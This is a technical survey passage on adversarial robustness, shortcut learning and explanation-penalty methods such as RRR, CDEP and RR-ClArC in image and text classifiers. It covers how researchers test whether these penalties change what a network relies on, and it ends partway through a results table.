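Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the main results in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtaining 62.0% and 33.4% on the two mislabelled sets. They then measured how many attacks use features of the data rather than flaws in one network. For each network they attacked, they trained four others in the same way from different random starting weights. An alteration that fools only the original network has probably exploited a flaw, which they call an adversarial bug. About 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary network barely affected the other four at ε = 1/255, compared with only 0.2% at ε = 8/255. Non-robust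 features therefore explain most strong attacks but not most weak ones.

A network can therefore become more robust without learning better features. In the same study, sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights, raised accuracy at ε = 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. However, the input change needed to manipulate the network's features was no larger than before, at about 0.013 per pixel value. For an adversarially trained network, it was 0.051.

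The robust dataset also gave limited protection. Training on Crawford and colleagues' version gave 42.2% accuracy at ε = 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had taken this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found instead that the gap arose because the network trained on the robust set had learned non-robust features again. Which features a network learns depends on how it processes its input, so filtering the data once does not ensure that it learns only robust features.

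Robust and non-robust features may not be separate things. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, suppressing non-robust features would remove part of the core feature.

A rival explanation is that the sensitivity comes from the network instead of the data. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share directions, which is called superposition. An attacker can then disturb one feature by changing others that overlap with it. In small artificial networks, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an image network, it showed only that robustness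 affects superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) removed superposition in a similar artificial setting and then found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts.

Whichever account is right, a robust feature need not be a core feature. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label in the data at hand, as the background in Waterbirds does.

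### Why robust networks have readable gradients

Another reason to trust robust networks is that their input gradients often show the outline of the object in the image, whereas those of ordinary networks usually resemble noise.

Ross and Doshi-Velez saw readable gradients with the input-gradient penalty, and a small study with 11 people supported this observation. They altered images of handwritten digits until a network read each one as a different, chosen digit. People also preferred the chosen digit for 16.4% of the images made against penalised networks, compared with 2.0% for ordinary ones. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) also reports readable gradients with randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input.

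Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation for why robustness penalties make a model's gradients look like parts of images. Realistic images fill only a small part, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel combinations. A robustness penalty discourages sensitivity in every direction. The ordinary loss counteracts this only in directions that help to separate the classes, and these lie along the manifold. Sensitivity to meaningless noise therefore disappears first, and the image-like part of the gradient remains. They prove that, for very small random noise, the off-manifold share of a model's sensitivity equals the off-manifold share of its squared gradient.

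They also divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. The gradients of the best possible classifier highlight only the signal. In their example of cats and dogs photographed in varied places, the signal is the animal, because the background is unrelated to the label. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label, so it would count as signal. A readable gradient may therefore show a clear shoreline instead of a bird.

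The link between readability and robustness also runs the other way:

- Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly for readable gradients and found that they became substantially more robust.
- Noack and colleagues trained networks to match gradient maps taken from an adversarially trained network, which also increased robustness.
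- Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, improved robustness by concentrating the gradient on the edges in the image. Backgrounds have edges too, so this does not favour the object.

Readable gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness either. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports them in networks trained against very weak attacks. These networks were nearly as accurate as ordinarily trained ones but were not highly robust.

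### When robust training keeps the shortcut

Adversarial training can favour a shortcut. Suppose a linear model receives two inputs, an object cue and a background cue. The object cue always matches the label, with a value of +0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other. The background cue is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of the training examples. The attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.1.

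Let w₁ ≥ 0 be the weight on the object and w₂ ≥ 0 the weight on the background. After the worst change, the margins are

- −0.05w₁ + 0.9w₂ if the background matches the label,
- −0.05w₁ − 1.1w₂ if it does not.

Any positive weight on the object lowers both margins, because the attacker can reverse a cue of 0.05 with a change of 0.1. A negative weight lowers them further. The best choice is therefore w₁ = 0, with w₂ at about 3 for the usual loss. The model then ignores the object and is right 95% of the time, but if the background matches the label in only 5% of cases after deployment, accuracy falls to 5%.

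Ordinary training can solve this task. If it runs long enough, it converges towards the max-margin solution, which puts all the weight on the object and is right in every case. Yet a robustness test would rank the background model above the object model, because under attack the background model keeps its 95% accuracy and the object model scores 0%.

The outcome depends on whether ε exceeds the amplitude of the object cue. At ε = 0.04, the object cue keeps an amplitude of 0.01 after the attack, so an adversarially trained model can rely on it alone. At ε = 0.1, spreading the cue over many pixels would not protect it, because the attacker can change every pixel by ε. Like adversarial training at this larger ε, a gradient penalty favours the background cue. Raising the margin by 1 takes a weight of 20 on the object but only 1 on the background, and the larger weight makes the model far more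 sensitive to input changes.

### Tests on image networks

The measurements by Moayeri and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in real networks. Besides Waterbirds, they used ImageNet-9, which places objects from photographs on new backgrounds. They measured how much accuracy dropped when the new background came from a random class instead of another image of the same class. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks and five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks had larger drops than ordinary networks. For a ResNet-50 trained against the strongest ℓ2 attack, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its initial value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

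To allow for the generally lower accuracy of adversarially trained networks, the team divided accuracy on each of two shifted test sets by accuracy on the original ImageNet images. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar damage but keeps the link between object and background, the ratio was roughly the same for all networks. On ObjectNet, which changes the usual cues by showing household objects in unusual places and positions, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. Because ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, this result does not isolate the effect of the background.

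The evidence is weaker for ℓ∞ training. When Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or its surroundings, ℓ2 training made networks relatively less sensitive to the object on both datasets tested. ℓ∞ training did so only on the dataset with ten broad classes, not on the one with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They suggest that shortcuts have a smaller scale when there are many similar classes. In some larger networks, ℓ∞ training even appeared to reduce reliance on the background, which their theory does not explain.

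Newer work helps explain the mixed results for ℓ∞ training, but without repeating these measurements on photographs. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the effect depends on the strength of the shortcut's correlation and on which cue separates the two classes more widely relative to its noise. They trained a linear classifier, altered the data to attack it, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. Their theoretical calculations used an ε of 0.01 and cue amplitudes between 0.5 and 3, so the attacker could never reverse a cue as in the example above.

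*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) also notes, citing studies from 2020, that robustness to attacks has not carried over to distribution shift. The evidence against treating robust networks as trustworthy therefore still comes largely from older image networks. It is strongest for ℓ2 training and for shortcuts that are large compared with the core feature.

### Costs in computing and accuracy

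Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because it searches for an attack on every batch of images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared it with an input-gradient penalty on ImageNet, using a Swin Transformer (an image network) that had already been trained in the ordinary way. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 4/255.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Time per batch, relative to ordinary training |
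|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | 2.5 |
| Adversarial, three attack steps | 77.2% | 56.1% | 3.9 |

The penalty achieved about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as long. Earlier attempts on ImageNet had done much worse, and the team traced the difference to the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. Older networks use ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, which makes the gradient hard to adjust smoothly. A ResNet-50 with ReLU lost accuracy under the penalty and gained little robustness. With a smooth activation function, the same architecture came very close to its adversarially trained counterpart.

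Double backpropagation accounts for much of the extra computation the penalty requires. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids this step by estimating the gradient's size from differences in the loss between nearby inputs. This made it possible to train robust ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

Ordinary accuracy falls more as ε grows, and the loss is larger for small networks. In the networks Moayeri and colleagues examined, ℓ∞ training at ε = 1/255 lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 75.8% to 72.1%, and training at 8/255 lowered it to 54.5%. At 8/255, the smaller ResNet-18 lost 27.7 percentage points, while a ResNet-50 with twice the width lost 16.2.

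## Penalties on the model's explanations

The input-gradient penalty makes a network less sensitive to every pixel, including those it should use. Explanation penalties raise the loss when the model's attributions disagree with human annotations of what is relevant. For example, training can penalise input gradients only on the pixels a person has marked as irrelevant.

### Penalising gradients under a mask

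Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a widely used version, known as RRR. Its loss on one example x is

−log p(y) + λ₁ · Σᵢ (Aᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log p(k))² + λ₂ · Σⱼ θⱼ².

Here p(k) is the probability that the network gives to class k, and y is the correct class. The mask A has Aᵢ = 1 where input i is irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The first term rewards correct predictions, the second penalises reliance on irrelevant inputs, and the third is the usual weight penalty. An example without a mask has Aᵢ = 0 everywhere, so the second term is zero. If Aᵢ = 1 everywhere, the second term covers the whole input.

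The penalty shrinks gradients for irrelevant inputs and does not penalise those for relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, and a small one can be correct when an example lies far from the decision boundary.

Summing the log-probabilities over all classes also closes the loophole in the penalty on the loss gradient, which a network can reduce by becoming more confident. For two classes, with score f and probability p for the positive class, the derivative inside the brackets is

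(1 − 2p) · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The factor 1 − 2p is close to 1 or −1 when the network is confident and zero when p = 0.5. The penalty therefore no longer becomes small when the network is confident but sensitive to an input. Training could lower the penalty by moving p towards 0.5, but the first term of the loss counteracts that.

A model with two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, illustrates one training step. The input x₁ is a cue from a digit's shape, and x₂ is a misleading grey patch. The weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, both inputs equal 1, and the label is positive. The mask marks x₂, λ₁ is 0.01, and there is no weight penalty.

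1. The forward pass gives f = 4 and p = 0.982.
2. A backward pass to the inputs gives a derivative of −2.89 for the patch. Its square times λ₁ adds 0.084 to the loss. The mask removes the derivative for the shape.
3. A backward pass to the weights combines two forces. The ordinary loss pushes each weight up by 0.018, while the penalty pushes w₂ down by 0.062 and w₁ down by 0.006.
4. With a learning rate of 1, w₂ falls to 2.956 and w₁ rises to 1.012.

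As w₂ falls over many steps, the model becomes less confident, so the ordinary loss pushes harder on w₁. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, that push would be 0.27, fifteen times as strong as at the start. The penalty thus undoes gradient starvation for this example.

### Two tests with known shortcuts

Ross and colleagues first tested the method on images of 5 × 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every image, and a network trained in the ordinary way always learned the corner rule.

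When the masks marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to using the top row. This took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of the masked images. At intermediate penalty strengths and numbers of masks, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

Masks can also reduce the amount of data a network needs. When the masks marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network needed fewer than 100 images to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Marking only the corners as irrelevant had the opposite effect on small datasets, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

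The other test, Decoy MNIST, has become a common benchmark. Each image of a handwritten digit has a grey patch in a random corner. The patch's shade indicates the digit in the training data but is random in the test data. Ordinary training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images. When masks marked the patches for the explanation penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without patches.

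The team could not rely on validation accuracy to choose λ₁, because validation data often contain the same shortcut as the training data. They recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about equally large. On their data, test accuracy was highest in that range, and a tenfold error in either direction made little difference. If λ₁ was far too large, the network did no better than guessing.

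### Searching for other explanations without masks

When nobody can supply masks, Ross and colleagues generate them from the model. They train a network normally and mark the inputs with the largest gradients, typically those at least 67% as large as the maximum. They then train a new network on the same data, penalising its gradients on the marked inputs. They add the inputs with the largest gradients in this network to the mask and repeat the process until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

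On the colour images, the second network learned the top-row rule, and the third, with both rules penalised, did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, the second network was already as accurate as one trained without patches, but the last network began to use the patches again. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most important words changed between networks, but test accuracy was unstable.

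The procedure still needs side information. It produces several models that fit the training data for different reasons, and an expert has to look at their explanations and pick one. This is easier than marking thousands of images, but it only works if at least one of the models uses the core feature.

### Which attribution to penalise

An input gradient describes one pixel at a time. That is a problem when the core feature and the shortcut occupy the same pixels, because no mask can separate them. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, address this with contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP). Contextual decomposition follows a chosen group of inputs S through the network and splits the final scores into two parts, β(S) from that group and γ(S) from everything else. The penalty is

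Σ |β(S) − target(S)|,

summed over the groups that the designer wants to control. A target of zero tells the network to ignore a group.

The test of CDEP used digits whose colour matched the class in training and was inverted in the test data. A single pixel carries only colour, while a group of pixels can carry shape, so CDEP penalised the contribution of single pixels. This weakened the network's reliance on colour but was far from removing it. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, compared with 0.2% for RRR and 10% for guessing.

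CDEP can also increase the importance of an input. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Rieger and colleagues encouraged a network to give more weight to race and its interactions with other features. Among people who did not reoffend, the share the network flagged for incarceration fell from 47% to 39% for Black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Hiding race from the network was less effective, giving rates of 44% and 23%. As in the example of the red cars, a model may need the protected attribute to correct for that attribute's links with other features.

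Other penalties act on attributions from deeper layers. Grad-CAM, a common choice for image networks, uses the activation maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last. It multiplies each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, sums the results and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap of the image. For text, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes a penalty that fits a network's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, to a mask of the words that justify the label. However, Rieger and colleagues note that attention is often not the same as explanation.

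A simple gradient penalty can work better than penalties on more elaborate attributions. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compares three penalties on images of clothing with a small decoy patch at a known place. Ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy on the test images. RRR, the simple gradient penalty, raised this to 89.4%, a version with Grad-CAM to 78.6% and CDEP to 76.7%. A network trained without the decoy reached 89.1%.

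### Punishing the background or rewarding the object

A designer also has to decide whether the penalty should discourage attribution outside the marked region, encourage attribution inside it, or do both. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compares four such losses on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs that often show several kinds of object. It uses bounding boxes, which are quicker to draw than exact outlines. In the table, bᵢ is 1 if pixel i is inside a box and 0 otherwise, sᵢ is the pixel's attribution, scaled so that the largest absolute value is 1, and sᵢ⁺ is the positive part of the attribution, scaled in the same way.

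| Loss | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | average of \|bᵢ − sᵢ⁺\| | Fills the box evenly and empties the background |
| Cross-entropy | −Σ bᵢ log sᵢ⁺ / Σ bᵢ | Rewards attribution in the box, ignores the background |
| Generalised RRR | Σ (1 − bᵢ) sᵢ² | Punishes the background, ignores the box |
| Energy | −Σ bᵢ sᵢ⁺ / Σ sᵢ⁺ | Raises the share of positive attribution in the box |

The Energy loss suits boxes because it doesn't depend on where in the box the attribution falls. If a bird fills half of its box and receives all the attribution, the Energy loss is at its minimum of −1, but the L1 loss still penalises the model for the empty half.

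In the comparison, the Energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification performance and the share of attribution inside the boxes, across networks and attribution methods. The L1 loss was best at making the highlighted area match the box. When the team enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, results with the Energy loss hardly changed, while those with the L1 loss became clearly worse.

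With boxes on only 25 VOC images, 1% of the training set, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them.

A penalty at the final convolutional layer worked well for all the networks, but at the input layer it worked best for B-cos networks, whose design makes each prediction an exact sum of pixel contributions. One B-cos network had 71.7% of its attribution inside the boxes and an F1 score of 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and 69.0% for the best ordinary network.

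These scores mostly measure the same attributions that training optimised, so they cannot show by themselves that the model now uses different features. Classification performance usually fell somewhat as attribution moved into the boxes, though some models improved on both classification and localisation. Rao and colleagues point out that the VOC and COCO test images contain the same backgrounds as the training images, so a model that ignores context loses useful information.

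To test the effect of a misleading background, they used a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird matched its background. With boxes on 1% of the training images, the Energy loss raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, which is only slightly better than guessing, and the L1 loss raised it to 51.1%. When the task was to classify the background, and the marks covered everything outside the boxes, the Energy loss raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8%.

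Attribution outside a box can also be legitimate. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, therefore treat boxes as incomplete guidance and penalise only the regions that support the prediction. Their method cuts an image into regions and ranks them with a score for each set of regions S:

p(y | only S visible) + 1 − p(y | S hidden).

If the top-ranked region lies mostly outside the box, training lowers its score. Training penalises each later region outside the box for whatever it adds to the score, so background that adds nothing is not penalised. The method improved accuracy and agreement with the boxes for image classifiers. A preliminary study, with one run on 936 tasks, found the same improvements for an agent that clicks on elements of a computer interface.

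### Shortcuts with no fixed place

Some shortcuts cannot be boxed in at all. If the images of one class are brighter than the others, the shortcut affects every pixel, and a mask that covers it also covers the core feature. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, move the penalty from the pixels to the network's internal activity. Their method, RR-ClArC, starts with a network that has already learned the shortcut and represents the shortcut by a direction h in the activations a(x) of one layer. Further training then adds the penalty

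(∇ₐf(a(x)) · h)².

The expression in brackets is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along h. Reducing it to zero makes the output insensitive to small changes in that direction, wherever the shortcut appears in the image. The layers up to a(x) must stay frozen, or training could encode the shortcut in another direction.

The team tested this on hand X-rays, from which a network had to estimate bone age. They brightened the X-rays from one age class during training, then brightened every image for testing. A VGG-16 network scored 49.8% with both ordinary training and RRR, and 77.7% with RR-ClArC. They also hid a signal in the lowest bits of the pixel values of skin images, where people can hardly see it.

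The penalty relies on h being the direction in which the shortcut changes the activations. The usual method trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with and without the shortcut and takes its weights as h, but these weights can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the shortcut adds 1 to the first of two activations, and the same random noise affects both. The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1), although the shortcut acts along (1, 0). A network with the gradient (1, 1) would then have a penalty of zero and still respond fully to the shortcut.

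Dreyer and colleagues instead use the covariance between the activations and a label t that is 1 if the image contains the shortcut and 0 otherwise:

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄),

where ā and t̄ are averages. In the example, this gives the correct direction, because the second activation has no correlation with the shortcut. In their tests on VGG-16, the cosine similarity with the average change that the shortcut actually caused was over 0.9, compared with less than 0.6 for directions from linear classifiers. According to Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the images should also come from a single class. Otherwise the shortcut's correlation with the label mixes the core feature into h, and the penalty suppresses both.

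The penalty can also apply to one class at a time. In one experiment, a timestamp was a shortcut for the class "tench", a fish, but similar digits help to recognise digital clocks. Penalising only the tench score removed the shortcut without lowering accuracy on clocks and related classes. Even with a good direction, the penalty can do harm if the layer represents the shortcut and a useful concept along overlapping directions.

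### Letting a second network find the shortcut's place

A different way to avoid drawing masks is to train a second network to predict the shortcut and use its heatmap as the mask. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train both networks together with the loss

L(label) + λ_c · L(shortcut) + λ_s · similarity(H_label, H_shortcut),

where the two H are Grad-CAM heatmaps. If the network that classifies birds looks at the same place as the one that classifies backgrounds, the similarity term rises.

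The table gives worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50. Group DRO, by Sagawa and colleagues, trains on the group where the model performs worst. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs. Its hard version pairs each breed with two backgrounds in the training data and different ones in the test data. The last two columns use different measures of similarity between heatmaps.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | eX2L, absolute error | eX2L, cosine |
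|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 25.1% | 63.8% | 67.6% | 66.2% |
| Waterbirds | 23.7% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| CelebA | 39.6% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| Spawrious, hard | 54.9% | 54.4% | 66.3% | 64.3% |

Group DRO is a fairer comparison for eX2L than ordinary training is, because Group DRO and eX2L both drew training examples equally from all groups, while ordinary training did not. Without this balanced sampling, the worst-group accuracy of eX2L with the cosine measure fell from 85.7% to 18.1% on the Waterbirds validation images. Much of eX2L's improvement over ordinary training may therefore come from the sampling.

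eX2L's main gain over group DRO is on the hard version of Spawrious, and it is uncertain. The standard deviation over three runs was 8.7 percentage points. With other similarity measures, eX2L did no better than group DRO, and with one it averaged 38.0%. With the larger and more modern network ConvNeXt-Base, its lead over group DRO shrank from 11.9 points to 2.8. On an easier version of Spawrious, group DRO was ahead. Medina and colleagues did not compare eX2L with refitting the final layer, a simpler use of the same group labels.

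Heatmaps are also less useful when the label and the shortcut are in the same part of the image. On CelebA, hair colour and gender both involve the hair, and the strict pixel-by-pixel measure did worse than the more tolerant cosine measure.

### Costs and required knowledge

Penalties on gradients need second derivatives and therefore double backpropagation. Reported training times vary widely:

| Method | Network and data | Time relative to ordinary training |
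|---|---|---|
| RRR | Small network, Decoy MNIST | 2.4 |
| CDEP | Small network, Decoy MNIST | 3.6 |
| RRR | VGG-16 | 1.7 |
| RR-ClArC | VGG-16 | 1.2 |
| eX2L | ResNet-50, Spawrious | 1.95 |

CDEP computes its attributions in the forward pass and needs no second derivatives. Rieger and colleagues describe it as far more efficient than gradient penalties, but in their own measurements on Decoy MNIST it was slower than RRR and used more memory. Its efficiency advantage appears when the early layers are frozen. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that CDEP also requires special rules for each type of layer, so it may be hard or impossible to use with attention-based networks.

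Penalising a deeper layer saves time because the extra backward pass can stop there. Dreyer and colleagues give this as one reason RR-ClArC needs little compute. Rao and colleagues made training 1.7 times faster by penalising an intermediate layer instead of the input, and the attributions at the input improved by a similar amount. eX2L avoids second derivatives by treating the gradients in its heatmaps as constants, but it has to train two networks.

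Annotation can cost more than computing, especially when only experts can do it, but a simple rule can sometimes replace it. In a collection of skin photographs, coloured patches appear in about half of the images of benign lesions and in none of the images of cancer. Rieger and colleagues found the patches automatically by looking for areas whose colour differed strongly from a typical Caucasian skin tone. Such a rule could mark darker skin itself as irrelevant.

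The penalty on these patches improved performance only slightly. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. Excluding the images with patches from training, with no penalty, gave 0.88. In the later comparison in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, neither CDEP nor RRR improved accuracy on skin images without patches.

RR-ClArC and eX2L need only a shortcut label for each image, but these labels can also be hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with SpRAy, a tool that groups images with similar attribution maps. It worked poorly in the cases where a correction matters most, when the features were complex or the mismatched groups were very small.

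All these labels depend on someone having noticed the shortcut. Rieger and colleagues found a second one in the skin photographs. Doctors more often place a ruler beside a lesion they think is cancerous, and a rough count found rulers or similar scales in 13% of the cancer images and 5% of the benign ones. The network with the penalty on patches still used the rulers. A mask that marks everything outside the lesion as irrelevant would have covered both shortcuts, but not a shortcut inside the lesion.

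## How explanations are used to test whether a penalty worked

After training with an explanation penalty, a network's attributions are usually closer to the human marks, because the network is trained to match them. It may still use the same features as before. To check whether it does, researchers compare attributions with human marks, look for patterns across many attributions, probe directions in the network's internal activity, or change the input and see whether the prediction changes.

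Plausibility measures how well an explanation agrees with human annotations, while faithfulness measures how well it matches what the prediction depends on. In Waterbirds, an attribution map that highlights only the bird is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network's prediction depends on the background.

### Overlap with human marks

Overlap tests measure plausibility. The pointing game counts how often the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the region people marked. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all attribution inside that region. Intersection over union turns the highest-scoring pixels into a mask and divides the area it shares with the marked region by the area the two cover together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a map can overlap perfectly with the marked region even when the model relies on something outside it.

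*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty on 3,064 MRI images of three types of brain tumour. The penalty is smaller when flipping or cropping an image changes its Grad-CAM heatmap to match. It does not use radiologists' tumour outlines, so these could serve as an independent check. The penalty raised the pointing-game score from 27.2% to 36.0% and the share of attribution inside the tumour from 11.2% to 18.0%.

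Better overlap between the attribution and the tumour does not show that the network now diagnoses from the tumour. Earlier work on this dataset found that the tumour type can be predicted from the rest of the image, partly because of how people selected the slices. For pituitary tumours, the penalised network was 94.3% accurate with only 5.1% of its attribution inside the tumour.

### Changing the input

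Deletion and insertion tests measure the faithfulness of an explanation. A deletion test removes pixels from highest to lowest attribution and records how quickly the probability of the predicted class falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. If the explanation is faithful, the probability should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second.

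On the tumour images, these tests gave conflicting results. The area under the insertion curve improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third test, which removes whole regions, gave 0.57 for both networks. Akter and colleagues used only one random seed, and the differences were no larger than the variation between groups of patients. The penalty therefore made the explanations more plausible but not clearly more faithful.

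The results also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. If a tester paints over the bird in a Waterbirds image with grey, the grey patch still has the shape of a bird, and the training set contained no such images. More importantly, a deletion test measures how accurate the explanation is, so a map that correctly shows a network relying on the shoreline scores well even though the network should be using the bird.

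A more direct test changes the shortcut itself and needs no attributions. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag on all the images from one age class. They then added the tag to untagged X-rays that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured the share of predictions that switched to the tagged class, which they call the spurious score. They treated a network as reliant on the tag if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

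This test shows reliance on the shortcut without assuming that any explanation is faithful, but the tester must know the shortcut and be able to insert it. The tester must also check that the network responds to the core feature, because even a network that gives the same answer to every image would have a low score.

### Clustering attribution maps

Looking at a few attribution maps can miss a shortcut that appears in only some images. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced, sorts the maps of a whole dataset into clusters. Delzer and Bender describe the steps:

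1. Compute an attribution map for every image. SpRAy normally uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the neurons of each layer according to their contributions.
2. Measure how similar the maps are, and link each map to its nearest neighbours in a graph. For maps hᵢ and hⱼ, a common measure of similarity is exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
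3. Use the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph to give each map a short list of coordinates.
4. Cluster the coordinates, then look at the images in each cluster to work out what they have in common.

In one example, half the images of the digit 0 were red and the rest white. SpRAy produced two clusters, one where the network recognised the digit by its colour and one where it used the shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted the method to larger datasets by plotting the coordinates from step 3 in two dimensions to inspect them visually.

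SpRAy can suggest shortcuts that nobody had thought to look for. It can also use attributions from deeper layers, which helps when two concepts occupy the same pixels. But it can miss very small clusters, and a person still has to decide whether a cluster reflects a shortcut or a legitimate way of recognising the class. If a cluster disappears after training with a penalty, the network may have stopped using the shortcut, or the penalty may only have changed the attribution maps.

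### Testing a concept direction

Concept tests check whether the output is sensitive to a named concept, such as "hospital tag". They measure the quantity that RR-ClArC penalises, which is the rate at which a class score changes as one layer's activations move along the concept's direction. TCAV, a widely used version, reports the fraction of a class's images for which this rate is positive.

Like the spurious score, a concept test can only check concepts that somebody has thought of. Its result also depends on the layer and on how well the direction captures the concept, and it measures only the effect of small movements along that direction. Low sensitivity after RR-ClArC training shows that the optimisation succeeded, but the tester still has to add and remove the shortcut in real images to find out whether the penalty worked.

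### Grading a model by the attribution it was trained on

The same circularity affects any penalty on attributions, and a network can satisfy such a penalty without changing how it makes predictions. An attention layer, for example, multiplies each word's value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a film review contains the words "film", which nobody marked, and "dull", which annotators did. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and their values are 1 and 4, so each word contributes 0.8. Training could swap the weights to 0.2 and 0.8 and change the values to 4 and 1. "Dull" would then have the larger weight, as the annotators wanted, but each word would still contribute 0.8.

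In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2024) describe this way of satisfying the penalty and another, in which the network moves its use of unmarked words into lower layers that the penalty does not cover. To see whether real models do something similar, they trained the language model BigBird on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They repeated each kind of training with 15 random seeds. The penalty was the mean absolute difference between the attention weights in the top layer and marks showing which words justify the label.

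They then measured agreement with the marks using four attribution methods not used in training. Input-times-gradient multiplies each word's input vector by the gradient of the output. ALTI tracks how information from different words mixes in each layer. The other two methods are versions of DecompX, which splits each word's representation into contributions from the input words and follows them through the network, with or without the final classifier.

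The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability, in percent, that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. Random scores would give 50. In the last two rows, the team used attention rollout for training, a method that combines the attention weights of all layers. "Constrained" training is explained below.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classifier | DecompX without |
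|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Constrained, on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |

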